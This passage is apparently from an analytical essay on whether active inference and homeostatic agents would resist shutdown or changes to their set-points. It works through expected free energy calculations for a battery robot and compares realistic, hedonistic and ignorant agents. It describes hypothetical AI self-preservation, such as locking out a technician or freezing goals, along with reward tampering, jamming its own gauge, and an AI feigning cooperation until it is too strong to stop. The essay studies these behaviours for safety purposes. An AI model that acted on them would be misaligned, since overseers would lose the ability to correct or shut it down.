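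Their distinction is useful for the shutdown question because an agent can prevent a shutdown only if it can anticipate it, or at least respond to signs of it. But the free energy principle applies equally to agents that can do this and pendulums that can't, so we have to look at how each one works to tell them apart.

### Disputes about the mathematics

The description may also cover less than its supporters first thought. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) points out that Friston and his co-authors had used two definitions of a Markov blanket. The first requires that the inside and outside don't influence each other directly, and the second is the statistical definition above. The paper constructs some systems that meet only the first definition and others that meet only the second.

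One thing can carry information about another even when neither directly influences the other. Suppose the robot unplugged a lamp yesterday and remembers doing so. Today its camera points at a wall and its motors are still. The robot's memory and the lamp don't directly influence each other, but anyone who could read the memory would learn something about the lamp that the camera and motors don't reveal.

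Biehl and colleagues also give a counterexample to the original proof that such systems appear to minimise free energy. A later version of the proof added a condition that blocks some kinds of interaction. Biehl and colleagues show that this condition, combined with the first definition of a blanket, prevents the sensory states from directly affecting the internal states, which makes it odd to call them sensory.

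In their reply, Friston and colleagues say that the principle applies only to systems that meet both definitions, and admit that early versions did not make this explicit. They also say it doesn't matter how far the system's supposed belief is from the correct one, as long as the gap is about the same everywhere, because free energy and surprise then have the same slope. They concede that nothing guarantees the gap will be this uniform.

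In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied some of the simplest possible candidates, linear systems with weak connections and random noise. Only a narrow range of them met the principle's conditions. Those that did generally needed a symmetry between the system's effect on its surroundings and their effect on it, which we don't expect in a living thing.

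Aguilera and colleagues then tested how well free energy predicts behaviour in systems that do qualify. They compared how the most likely outside state actually changed with how it would change if it followed the free energy slope. The two diverged even with very little noise, because the slope leaves out the system's history and small errors accumulate. They liken the free energy description to saying that a population maximises its evolutionary fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what one animal will do next.

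Defenders accept most of the calculations but dispute what follows from them:

- Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, work out exactly when missing connections produce a blanket. They argue that whether such systems are rare depends on which systems we expect to find. If parts mostly interact with their neighbours, blankets should become more common as systems get larger.
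- Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, says that linear systems simply settle down to a fixed point, so the principle has nothing interesting to add about them. He conjectures that a version about the probabilities of whole paths, rather than single states, would avoid the problems.
- Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, argue that the principle never implied the match that Aguilera and colleagues tested. On their account, it leaves open whether systems really minimise free energy or whether we can merely describe them that way.

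The last reply defends the principle but removes most of its predictive power. Friston and colleagues say that even where the description holds, it holds only on average. A permanent shutdown happens once, so the principle can't be used to predict whether a particular robot will resist it.

Engineers can still use the principle to design agents. Biehl and colleagues note that their criticisms don't apply to agents that researchers assume from the start to minimise free energy. If an engineer programs a robot to minimise free energy, it will do so whether or not the principle is true of everything else.

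### Agents that "want to be themselves"

Some supporters of active inference make the stronger claim that its agents, by construction, want to be themselves for as long as possible. They conclude that such agents are reflectively stable, meaning that an agent that examined its own goals would not choose to replace them. If an agent does redefine itself, they say, it then wants to be the redefined version. The only exception they allow is an agent that wants to stop existing, as some people do.

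The claim draws on the idea of self-evidencing. As Kiverstein and colleagues explain it, Friston thinks an organism's model centres on a belief that the organism will continue to exist. When a hungry organism eats, for example, it produces evidence for this belief.

The free energy principle doesn't imply that an agent wants to keep existing, whether we treat it as a description of things that persist or as a recipe for building agents. A pebble persists, and in that sense provides evidence of its own existence, but it doesn't want anything. If an engineer gives a robot a strong prior belief that it will always be running, the robot has something like a desire to continue. A robot that expects to be off for a third of the time and on for the rest has no such desire, even though both robots minimise free energy.

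The exception also depends on assuming that the agent wants to go on existing, so it is hardly surprising that the agent still wants this when it reflects on the matter. To predict how a given machine will respond to an off switch, we need to know whether it wants to go on existing in the first place.

It is also unclear whether agents that want to "be themselves" would resist modification. If an agent counts any redefined version as itself, wanting to be itself gives it no reason to prevent a change to its goals. If it counts only its present version, it does have a reason, but its wish to be itself may then conflict with redefining itself at all. The engineer would have to specify which definition of "itself" the robot's model contains.

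## How an active inference agent evaluates being switched off

Suppose an engineer builds the battery robot as an active inference agent. The robot has a model that predicts what it would observe under each plan, and a preference prior that sets how often each observation should occur. It scores each plan by its expected free energy and favours those with the lowest scores. Whether it resists shutdown depends on how the scores of plans that leave it switched off compare with the scores of the rest.

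### Risk and ambiguity

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define the score as the sum of two terms:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the agent's predictions are from its preferences. If q(o) is the predicted probability of an observation and c(o) is its preferred probability, then

risk = Σ q(o) ln( q(o) / c(o) )

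Risk is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Da Costa and colleagues calculate it for states of the world instead of observations, but the result is the same as long as each state produces a distinct observation.

Ambiguity measures how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the state of the world. It is zero for a gauge that always shows the true charge, and ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for a gauge that shows one of two readings with equal probability. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

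For each plan, the agent sums both terms over every step up to its horizon. It gives the plan a probability proportional to exp(−expected free energy), so a plan that scores one nat lower is 2.7 times as probable. In the standard scheme, it then adds up the probabilities of all the plans that start with the same action, and takes the action with the largest total. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) uses a version with a further term, novelty, which lowers the score of plans that would teach the agent how its environment works.

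Researchers haven't settled on one definition of expected free energy. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues compare four formulations and try to derive them all from one starting point. Starting from risk over observations yields all four, but nobody has rigorously justified that starting point, and it limits which preferences an agent can have. Risk over states has a justification but yields only two of the four. The choice of definition can determine whether an agent resists shutdown, as an example below shows.

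### Ten steps and three readings

Suppose the robot can get three readings: in bounds, out of bounds, and off. Someone is about to switch it off for the next ten steps. If it prevents this, it predicts that at each step it has a 90 per cent chance of being in bounds and a 10 per cent chance of being out of bounds. If it allows the shutdown, it predicts the reading "off" at every step. Each state has its own reading, so there is no ambiguity.

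| Preferred probabilities (in bounds, out of bounds, off) | Accepting shutdown | Staying on | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 46.1 nats | 0.1 nats | resists |
| 0.09, 0.01, 0.90 | 1.1 nats | 23.0 nats | accepts |

In the top row, being off adds ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, to a plan's expected free energy at each step. Staying on adds almost nothing, because the predictions nearly match the preferences. A difference of 46 nats makes the plan to stay on about 10²⁰ times as probable as the plan to accept shutdown. In the bottom row, being off adds only ln(1/0.90), or 0.1 nats, at each step, while staying on adds 2.3.

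With the preferences in the top row, the robot would spend all ten steps out of bounds to avoid being switched off, because the 24-nat penalty for doing so is smaller than the penalty for being off.

An engineer could produce a much stronger aversion by accident. If the preferred probability of being off is one in a million, the penalty for shutdown is 138 nats over ten steps. If that probability is zero, the penalty is infinite, which could happen if the engineer assigned probability only to the readings of a working robot. Torresan and colleagues remark that how to specify preferences has been largely overlooked.

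The preferred probability of being off also differs from the probability that the robot predicts. Champion and colleagues warn that some of the earlier literature confused the two. A robot may correctly predict that its owners will turn it off every night and still have a preferred probability of 0.01 for being off, which gives it a reason to prevent the shutdown.

### What the model predicts after shutdown

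A robot takes no readings while it is off, so its model includes "off" as a possible reading only if the engineer adds it. If the engineer doesn't, and the software records a missing charge reading as zero, the robot will predict that it will be out of bounds while off.

The engineer could also build a model with no observations after shutdown and stop adding up the score at that point. Being off then adds nothing to the score, which the agent tries to minimize, while staying on for ten steps still adds 0.1 nats. Neither risk nor ambiguity can be negative, so without a novelty term no plan can score better than stopping immediately. The same is true for an agent whose rewards are all negative and whose death counts as zero. For a robot with these preferences, the advantage of stopping grows with the horizon, to about 10 nats over a thousand steps.

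Over ten steps, the advantage of being off is so small that the method of choosing matters. If the robot considers one plan for being off and one for staying on, their probabilities are about 53 and 47 per cent, and it chooses to be off. If it considers two equally good plans for staying on, each has 0.9 times the weight of the plan to be off. Together they have 1.8 times its weight, so the robot stays on even though both plans have worse scores. Da Costa and colleagues attribute such problems to the standard scheme counting courses of action that the agent would not later choose. A recursive scheme called sophisticated inference assumes that the agent will make the best choice at each later step. An agent using it would compare the scores of 0 for being off and 0.1 for staying on, and choose to be off.

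The agent may also be unsure which readings it would get while off. If its model represents being off as a state that produces each of the three readings a third of the time, each step spent off adds an ambiguity of ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. The table gives the totals for ten steps. In one column the preferences are over states, and in another the same numbers are used as preferences over observations.

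| Preferred probabilities (in bounds, out of bounds, off) | Being off, risk over states | Being off, risk over observations | Staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 57.0 | 23.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.09, 0.01, 0.90 | 12.0 | 23.7 | 23.0 |

The robot in the top row resists shutdown whether it calculates risk over states or over observations. The robot in the bottom row accepts shutdown if it calculates risk over states, but narrowly resists if it calculates risk over observations. In the second calculation, the robot would accept shutdown based on the risk alone, which is 12.7 nats, but adding the 11 nats of ambiguity makes it resist.

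Champion and colleagues would object to the preferences behind that last result. They show that the readings an agent can consistently prefer depend on the readings the world can produce according to its model. Here the robot prefers to read "off" 90 per cent of the time, but nothing it could do would satisfy that preference, because being off produces that reading only a third of the time and running never does.

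Uncertainty can also make shutdown more attractive. Suppose the robot thinks that being off always produces the same reading, but doesn't know which one. Being switched off would resolve this uncertainty, unlike ambiguity, which is noise that learning can't remove. Learning the reading is worth ln 3, or 1.1 nats, in novelty. Even if the robot counts that gain only once, the expected free energy of being off falls from 23.7 to 22.6 nats, which is lower than that of staying on. A robot that is off can't learn anything unless someone turns it on again, but an engineer would have to build that fact into the model.

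### The dark room

Critics argue that anything that minimises surprise should want to live in a dark room, and being switched off is a lot like being in one. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The information theorist argues that if surprise depends only on how much an agent's sensations vary, the agent should find the least stimulating place it can and never leave. But if surprise depends on the agent's model, almost any behaviour is unsurprising under some model, and the principle that agents minimise surprise seems true by definition. For example, someone who arrives at a football match and sees the players running round the edge of the pitch can remove the surprise by deciding that it is an athletics meeting.

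The physicist gives the usual answer that an agent that expects a rich environment will leave a dark room. He adds that some animals evolved to live in caves and don't find the dark surprising. He admits that this is a tautology, but says that natural selection rests on the same one. The philosopher worries that the principle is a little too permissive, because it is compatible with so many ways of living.

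The answer explains why most animals leave dark rooms, but it doesn't guarantee that a robot would avoid being switched off. Natural selection has had a long time to remove animals whose models treated fatal places as normal. An engineer can give a robot any model, including one that treats being off as normal, just as a cave animal's model treats darkness as normal.

An agent's preferences can lead it into the dark room even if they don't refer to darkness. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) considers an agent that prefers transitions its world model can predict with certainty. Under the usual rule for choosing actions, it would stay in the most predictable region it knew. The paper avoids this by changing a scaling parameter while the agent explores. If such an agent had an off switch and its model predicted that it would stay off once switched off, being off would be the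 most predictable state available.

Another reply to the dark-room problem relies on curiosity. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues respond to the psychologists Sun and Firestone, who argued that the standard answers make the theory untestable. Seth and colleagues argue that an agent that minimises free energy over a long period has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it will leave the dark room to explore even if this brings more surprise at first. They say this leads to testable predictions, for instance about eye movements, but concede that it may not explain in detail why people read poetry or ride rollercoasters.

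Curiosity doesn't reliably keep an agent running, because the agent can run out of things to learn. For the robot whose score stops at shutdown, each step it stays on worsens its score by about 0.01 nats. It will keep running as long as it expects to learn more than that per step, but once it knows its surroundings well, it will prefer to be off.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, simulate an agent that starts in a maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other. It can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it goes left or right, it is trapped, and every later action produces the same observation.

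The agent plans only one step ahead, but it still visits the cue first because the cue provides one bit of information. Its empowerment (its control over what it observes next) rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. Its preference for cheese then leads it into the trap with the cheese, where its empowerment is zero. An agent with a strong preference for being off could likewise find out which button is the off switch and then press it.

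### How it differs from a reward maximiser

An engineer can turn a reward function into a preference prior by making the preferred probability of each state proportional to exp(β × reward). The logarithm of that probability is then β × reward plus a constant, so log preferences can replace rewards. A larger β makes the agent favour the highest-reward states more strongly.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that as β grows without limit, the plans with the lowest expected free energy are among those with the highest expected reward. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect the world and infers the state of the world exactly. Even then, the standard scheme is guaranteed to choose the best action only when planning one step ahead, while sophisticated inference is guaranteed to do so over any finite horizon. Under these conditions, an active inference agent has the same reasons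 to resist or accept shutdown as a reward maximiser with the corresponding rewards.

At ordinary values of β, the agent tries to match a distribution instead of pushing a quantity up. Da Costa and colleagues show the difference by rewriting risk:

risk = expected surprise − entropy of the predictions

Here surprise is the negative logarithm of the preferred probability. An agent that minimised only expected surprise would maximise reward. The entropy term makes the agent favour plans with uncertain results.

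Suppose the robot looks one step ahead and has a preferred probability of one third for being off and two thirds for running.

| Chance of being off | Risk | Expected surprise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1/10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 9/10 | 0.70 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

A reward maximiser would always try to lower its chance of being off. If that chance were nine in ten, the active inference agent would also try to lower it, but only to one in three. If it were one in ten, the agent would have a reason to raise it. The agent prefers running to being off, but it prefers a gamble between the two to running for certain. Thornley's First Theorem assumes that an agent prefers a higher chance of a better result, so it doesn't apply directly to this agent.

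An engineer shouldn't rely on this effect to prevent resistance, because it depends on mild preferences. Raising β from 1 to 10 increases the ratio between the two preferences from 2:1 to 1,024:1 and reduces the robot's ideal chance of being off from 33 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

The entropy term still matters when β is unlimited, because it breaks ties. Of the plans with the highest reward, the agent picks those that leave its future states most uncertain, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping options open. Suppose being off and four different running states all have the same reward, so each has a preferred probability of one fifth. A plan that is certain to leave the robot off diverges from these preferences by ln 5, or 1.61 nats. A plan that leaves it equally likely to be in any of the four running states diverges by only 0.22 nats, so the agent prefers that plan.

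So an engineer who tries to make the robot indifferent to being switched off by giving that state the same reward as each running state may produce a robot that prefers to stay on. This is because the robot, unlike an agent with a viability objective, favors plans that lead to a variety of states. To make the two plans in the example equally good, the engineer would have to give being off the same preferred probability as all four running states combined.

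One advantage of preference priors is that adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them, because their probabilities must add up to one. If "off" is among the states, its reward shifts with the others, so the constant can't turn being off from the best outcome into the worst. This no longer holds if the model stops at shutdown, because being off then scores zero whatever the preferences are.

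### Whether minimising free energy means seeking power

In 2022 a supporter of active inference went further and equated instrumental convergence with minimising expected free energy. The theory doesn't say how far ahead an agent should look, but the supporter argued that it seems natural to count the agent's whole life, which could be indefinitely long for an AI. The total expected free energy is then infinite, but the agent can still do better by learning to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that agents will seek abilities like these, which are useful for many goals.

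Planning well is useful under many preference priors, but survival isn't. The robot with a preferred probability of 0.90 for being off minimises expected free energy by accepting shutdown. It may still have instrumental goals. With a long horizon, it would have a reason to prevent people from turning it back on, perhaps by hiding before it switched itself off, and better planning would help it do this.

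The indefinite horizon can also reverse the conclusion. If the score stops accumulating penalties at shutdown, the total penalty for shutting down is finite, while the total for running forever is infinite unless the penalty per step falls fast enough. When the total for running is infinite, the agent should shut down, however small the penalty at each step.

The same argument includes a warning that an advanced AI might come to believe, perhaps by reading about the theory, that it is a free energy minimiser, and might sometimes put this belief ahead of the preferences its designers gave it. The belief alone favours neither accepting shutdown nor resisting it, because an agent confirms that it minimises free energy by doing whichever it prefers. The warning would apply to an agent that also believed it had to *remain* a free energy minimiser, but that belief amounts to a preference for survival.

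Hallgren (2023), in *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy*, reaches a similar conclusion through prediction. The course of a chess game depends partly on Alice and partly on her opponent, Bob. Hallgren says that if Alice could read Bob's mind, she could predict every future position and would have as much power as possible. Gaining power is therefore the same as reducing the part of the future that the environment determines, a quantity Hallgren calls environmental variational free energy. Hallgren hopes to use it to measure power-seeking inside neural networks, for example by tracking how well a system can predict the people it deceives.

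The step from prediction to control is weak, because an agent can predict an outcome without being able to change it. If Alice could read Bob's mind during a chess game, she might learn that he is about to checkmate her whatever she does. A robot that knows for certain that someone will switch it off at five o'clock can predict its future very well but has no power over it.

Hallgren also supports the argument with chess programs that give positions random values. These programs play better when they search more deeply, apparently because they end up in positions with more moves available. The essay compares this to rolling a twenty-sided die, where more rolls give a better chance of a 20. The comparison fits an agent that needs the best result, but a homeostatic agent may need only an acceptable one. If any roll above 1 will do, the chance of success is 95 per cent with one roll and 99.75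 per cent with two. A third roll then adds about a quarter of a percentage point, compared with about 4.5 points for an agent that needs a 20.

In the comments, a reader asked whether escaping death is the same as minimising free energy. Hallgren answered that it is, for goals that require action in the future. A dead parent can do nothing for its offspring, so from the parent's point of view their future is as uncertain as it could be. This reply doesn't apply to an agent whose goal concerns only its own readings. If the robot's model predicts with certainty that being off produces the reading "off", permanent shutdown removes all uncertainty about its readings, and by the essay's measure the robot would have the most power when it was off.

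Another commenter pointed out that an agent needs energy to maintain itself, and needs more as it becomes more powerful. Its power should therefore level off when it uses energy as fast as its surroundings supply it, or collapse if it uses up their reserves. The commenter also denied that deception is generally a good strategy. Deception may work in a single encounter, but agents that meet repeatedly and can gain from working together do better by being honest. Hallgren replied that over a long enough period, all agents compete for a fixed amount of energy, so an AI might pretend to cooperate until it was too strong to stop.

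Whether that reply is convincing depends on what the AI needs. A robot that needs only a steady supply of charge gains little by taking all the energy there is, so it has little reason to betray the people who keep its charger working. If it had a very long horizon and no limit on its reserves, it would have more reason to treat everyone else's energy use as a threat to its own supply. The reply is therefore more convincing for a maximiser than for a homeostatic agent, unless the homeostatic agent looks very far ahead.

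### Recent proposals for safe agents

Some active inference researchers have recently presented the framework as a route to safer AI. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) argues that the risk term makes agents cautious because it steers them away from outcomes that are improbable under their preferences. But if being off is one of those outcomes, a cautious agent will avoid shutdown. The paper also measures an agent's well-being by the evidence for its model of the world, and harm by the negative of that evidence. By this definition, switching off the same robot could harm or benefit it, depending on how its model represents the off state.

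In *The Missing Reward*, Wen (2025) suggests writing safety preferences directly into the preference prior. In one example, a laboratory assistant notices its sample turning acidic. A system rewarded only for speed might pour in concentrated base and splash corrosive liquid. An active inference agent with a preference against spills would measure the acidity first and then add the base carefully. Wen presents this as an alternative to engineering a reward for every hazard, but someone still has to include the preference against spills. Someone also has to choose a preferred probability for being off, and the rest of the prior won't supply a sensible value.

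Wilson and colleagues argue from their maze that only physical constraints work on agents with no empowerment, while agents with a lot of it need controls that act on their preferences. They conclude that as agents become more capable, governance should move from external constraints to changing what the agents prefer.

The maze doesn't support the claim that external constraints become less effective. Neither the well-informed agent nor an ignorant one can escape its trap, because neither has an action that opens it. An agent may also have high empowerment but be unable to reach its own power switch. A physical off switch stops working when the agent can block it and has a reason to. Even a highly capable agent would have no such reason if it had a suitable preference prior.

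## What happens when someone changes the set-points or the model

When someone switches a robot off, it stops producing readings, so its designer has to decide how to score that state. If someone modifies the robot instead, it keeps running and its objective can score what happens next, but the objectives from before and after the change may score the same future differently.

Suppose a technician wants to raise the battery robot's set-point from 50 units to 70. The robot penalises squared deviation from the set-point, looks ten steps ahead, and could lock a door to keep the technician out.

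### Three ways to judge the same change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can rewrite their own goals or policies. They defined three kinds of agent, which differ in how they value a future in which the goal has changed:

- A realistic agent foresees that it will act on the new goal, but judges the results by the goal it has now.
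- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent judges by its present goal and plans as if it will always act on that goal, whatever happens to it.

In their model, only the agent can change its goal. We can extend the definitions to the technician, because leaving the door unlocked is also an action that leads to a new goal. The table assumes that the robot can hold its charge exactly at its set-point, so it would score 0 without the change.

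| Kind of agent | Charge it predicts after the change | Target it judges by | Score over ten steps | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 70 | 50 | −4,000 | resists |
| Hedonistic | 70 | 70 | 0 | doesn't resist |
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 | 0 | neither resists nor seeks the change |

The realistic robot expects a penalty of (70 − 50)², or 400, at every step. This is Omohundro's argument that agents will protect their goals, applied to a battery. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its goal, any policy it later adopts will do equally well by that original goal. The agent can still modify itself, for example by rewriting its code to run faster.

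They also acknowledge that the agent will resist if its designers gave it the wrong goal and try to correct it. An agent that is supposed to learn its goal over time will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. A realistic robot that adjusts its set-point from experience would therefore have a reason to freeze the set-point at its current value.

### How strongly the realistic robot resists

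The penalty grows with the square of the change. Moving the set-point from 50 to 52 would give the realistic robot a penalty of only 4 points a step, or 40 over ten steps. If the technician moves the set-point to 70 over ten visits, 2 at a time, the robot judges each change by the set-point it has at the time, and would accept a penalty of at most 40 points to prevent it. That adds up to 400 points, compared with 4,000 for a single move. The total is this low only if the robot doesn't anticipate the later visits.

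A robot that accepts shutdown may still resist modification. Suppose its charge is typically 10 units from its set-point, as often above as below. If it is left alone, it scores −1,000 over ten steps. If its set-point is changed to 70, its charge will be around 60 half the time and around 80 the other half. Measured against the old set-point, the average penalty is then 500 per step, for a total score of −5,000. If penalties count only while the robot is running, being off scores 0, so it would rather be off than modified. If it reads its charge as zero when off, being off scores −25,000, so it would rather be modified than turned off.

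Whether a robot with a viability objective has reason to object to new limits depends on the direction in which someone moves them. The robot's limits are 20 and 80. If the technician narrows them to 30 and 70, a robot that stays within the new limits also stays within the old ones, so a realistic robot has little reason to object. If the technician raises them to 40 and 100, the robot foresees charging itself to 90, which counts as failure by its present limits.

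Even narrowing the limits can cause trouble. Suppose the robot's objective is to maximize the probability of never leaving its limits, and a fault takes its charge down to 25. Under the new limits it has already failed, and nothing it does can change that, so it might let its charge fall below the old limit of 20. A robot that foresaw this would have some reason to resist the change.

### Widening its own limits

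The hedonistic robot lets the technician in, but this doesn't make it easy to correct, because it always prefers a goal that is easier to meet. The easiest goal is one that every state satisfies.

Everitt and colleagues prove that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to give itself a goal that assigns the highest possible value to everything. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers that the text box for entering moves also accepts programming commands. It enters a command that sets the value of every position to 1, and no longer has any reason to play well.

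For the battery robot, this means widening its own limits. With limits of 20 and 80, its chance of staying inside them for ten steps is 0.904. If it changes them to include every possible charge, including zero, the chance becomes 1 and it has no reason to go to its charger. Under a homeostatic objective, it could get the same result by setting the weight on charge to zero or by making the set-point follow its current charge.

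The robot would then resist any attempt to restore the old limits, because that would bring its score back down to 0.904. So the same robot might accept a change if the new goal is easier to meet and resist it if the new goal is harder.

Everitt and colleagues say that in the worst case such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its false success, while in milder cases it wouldn't care whether anyone shut it down. They leave open which to expect. Whether the battery robot would resist depends on how its score treats being off. If the widened limits include being off, the robot scores 1 whether it is on or off, so it has no reason to resist shutdown. If it earns a point only for each step it runs, it has a strong reason to resist.

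### Changing the gauge instead of the target

A technician can get the same behaviour without changing the set-point. If they recalibrate the gauge so that a true charge of 70 reads as 50, the robot will hold its charge at 70 while its target remains 50.

Whether a realistic robot resists the recalibration depends on whether its objective refers to the true charge or to the reading. If it refers to the true charge, the robot loses 400 points a step, just as it does with the new set-point. If it refers only to the reading, the robot loses nothing, but it would also gain by jamming its own gauge at 50. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule this out. A realistic chess agent won't change its goal, but it might still alter the chess program so that it appears to be winning.

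### Leaving the change out of the calculation

The ignorant robot behaves best towards the technician, but it may damage itself by accident. Suppose the shortest route to its charger passes a strong magnet that would scramble its stored set-point. The robot plans as if it will keep aiming for 50, so it has no reason to avoid the magnet. Everitt and colleagues give the similar example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer.

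An agent can be ignorant in this sense even if it knows it can be modified. Its model may include the technician, the door and the new set-point, while its plans leave out how the new set-point would change its behaviour. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats this as a design choice.

The paper's example is a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to move diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward function itself by stepping on certain squares. The best strategy depends on the agent's design:

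- An ordinary reward maximiser makes both objects valuable and collects both.
- An agent that judges by its present reward function and foresees the correction avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that judges by its present reward function and ignores the correction neither avoids the user nor steps on the special squares, so it ends up collecting diamonds.

The ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function if that function doesn't directly affect anything else in the world and the reward depends only on the state of the world. The first condition could easily fail for the battery robot. If staff can see its set-point on a display and bring extra power to robots that need more, the robot has a reason to raise its set-point.

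A robot that ignores the change may still resist the visit if the technician has to unplug it for an hour, because it will lose charge. And if the technician is coming tomorrow and a power cut will follow, the robot won't charge up to 70 in advance, because it doesn't plan for its future target.

According to the paper, the designer has to decide whether protecting the goal from accidents matters more than letting users change it. A designer may also make this choice unknowingly through the training method. The paper cites analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the actions it actually takes, naturally take the change into account. Q-learning, which learns the value of the best available action, may naturally ignore it.

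The paper also describes an agent that tries to learn which goal its users intended. Such a robot would not know the right set-point and would treat the technician's choice of 70 as evidence about it. If it trusted the technician, it would have a reason to seek them out. It would see the new set-point as correcting its mistake about the goal rather than changing the goal.

### New set-points "by design"

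In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas claims that a homeostatic agent is naturally open to correction. It is designed to assume that its set-points may change, so long-range plans are of little use to it. When people give it new targets, it starts working toward them.

This can't be true of every homeostatic agent, because the realistic robot is homeostatic and would give up 4,000 points to keep its old target. Knowing that its set-point may change only helps it to resist. The hedonistic robot doesn't fit either, because Pihlakas says the agent shouldn't bring about changes to its own targets, and a hedonistic robot would do so whenever it could. He wants the agent neither to resist changes nor to cause them, which is how an agent behaves when it leaves them out of its calculations. He therefore needs the deliberate kind of ignorance, where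 the agent knows its targets may change but doesn't act on that knowledge.

His argument about long-range planning does offer some support. Suppose the charger can add at most two units per step, so a robot whose set-point is changed from 50 to 70 moves there gradually. Measured against the old set-point, the penalties are 4, 16, 36 and so on, up to 400 at the tenth step.

| Steps the robot looks ahead | Total penalty by the old target |
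|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,540 |
| 100 | 37,540 |

A realistic robot that looks only one step ahead would resist if doing so took less than 4 points of effort. Locking a door might take more than that. A short horizon therefore makes resistance too small to matter in many cases. But the robot yields in those cases because it doesn't look far enough ahead, and a designer who lengthened the horizon to make the robot more useful would bring the resistance back.

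Pihlakas lists changing an agent's targets among the open problems. He wants the agent to accept new targets without resisting, escaping or changing them back, but says people still have to work out the details and test them.

### Set-points that serve other set-points

Allostasis might seem to support Pihlakas, since animals change their own set-points all the time. A body can raise its target blood pressure in an emergency and lower it afterwards, so perhaps a robot built on the same principle would accept a new target from a technician.

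The body changes some set-points to protect others. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* describes a hierarchy of set-points in which the body may need to change a lower one to stay near a higher one. For example, an animal about to fight or flee temporarily raises its targets for blood pressure and stress hormones to serve the higher target of keeping its body intact. *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* attributes to Sterling the similar view that the brain adjusts set-points to support the health of the whole organism.

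Suppose the battery robot's higher goal is to keep its charge above 20, and its set-point is only a means to that. It expects a power cut that will last ten steps and use four units per step. If it starts at 50, it will end at 10, which is below the limit, but if it starts at 70, it will end at 30. The robot should welcome the technician's plan to move the set-point to 70, and might already have moved it there itself, but it should resist a technician who wants to move it to 40.

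Allostasis therefore makes a robot willing to accept changes lower in the hierarchy if they serve its current higher goal. If the technician wants to change the higher goal itself, for example by letting the charge fall to 5, the robot has the same reason to resist as before. A designer could make "use whatever set-points the staff choose" the top goal, but then the robot's willingness to accept changes would come mainly from that instruction rather than from allostasis.

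### Precision

In active inference, a set-point becomes a probability distribution over readings, with two numbers that a technician could change. The mean is the target. The precision, which is one divided by the variance, describes how tightly the agent expects its readings to cluster around the target.

Precision determines how much moving the set-point from 50 to 70 matters. If the preferred readings form a bell curve with variance v, and the change moves the predicted readings by d without altering their spread, the risk term of expected free energy rises by d²/(2v) at each step. For the move to 70, that is 2 nats per step with a variance of 100 and 50 nats with a variance of 4. A technician who wants to move a precise set-point might therefore do better to lower its precision first, although a robot that foresaw the move would object to the lower precision.

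*Consciousness in active inference* uses precision to explain why some quantities in the body are more flexible than others. Heart rate and blood pressure can change a lot when an animal has to run from a predator. Blood acidity and core body temperature have a higher, more constant precision, so they vary less.

When a reading differs from what the agent expected, the agent can either act on its body to bring the reading back or revise the expectation. *Interoceptive accuracy moderates the response to a glucose load* describes models in which the relative precision of the reading and the expectation determines which happens.

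Suppose the robot learns its set-point from experience, and the technician holds its battery at 70 for ten readings. If the old set-point and each reading have the same precision, a precision-weighted average moves the set-point to about 68. If the old set-point is a hundred times as precise as a reading, it moves only to about 52. In the first case, the technician has changed the robot's target without editing any software, and anyone else with access to the battery could do the same.

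### Value cores

*Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment* (Safron, Sheikhbahaee and colleagues, 2022) describes how an active inference agent might develop lasting values. The agent repeatedly chooses a course of action and learns preferences from what follows. Over time, this can produce "value cores", which are relatively stable, self-reinforcing states that the agent tries to return to in its plans and actions.

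If holding the battery at 50 had become part of a value core, a change in the stored number from 50 to 70 might not last. The robot's remaining habits and preferences would still favour 50, and acting on them would strengthen that preference again. This could happen without the robot resisting, in the sense of spending effort to prevent the change. It might let the technician in and then drift back to 50 over the following week, without having predicted the visit.

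Safron and colleagues think this stability could make AI safer. They hope to cultivate agents whose values stay consistent with both individual and shared human values. They also argue that intelligence and values are entangled in such agents, which could make it easier to avoid combining great intelligence with harmful values. However, the description of a value core doesn't restrict it to good values, so the stability that would help preserve good values would also make it harder to correct an agent that had learned bad ones.

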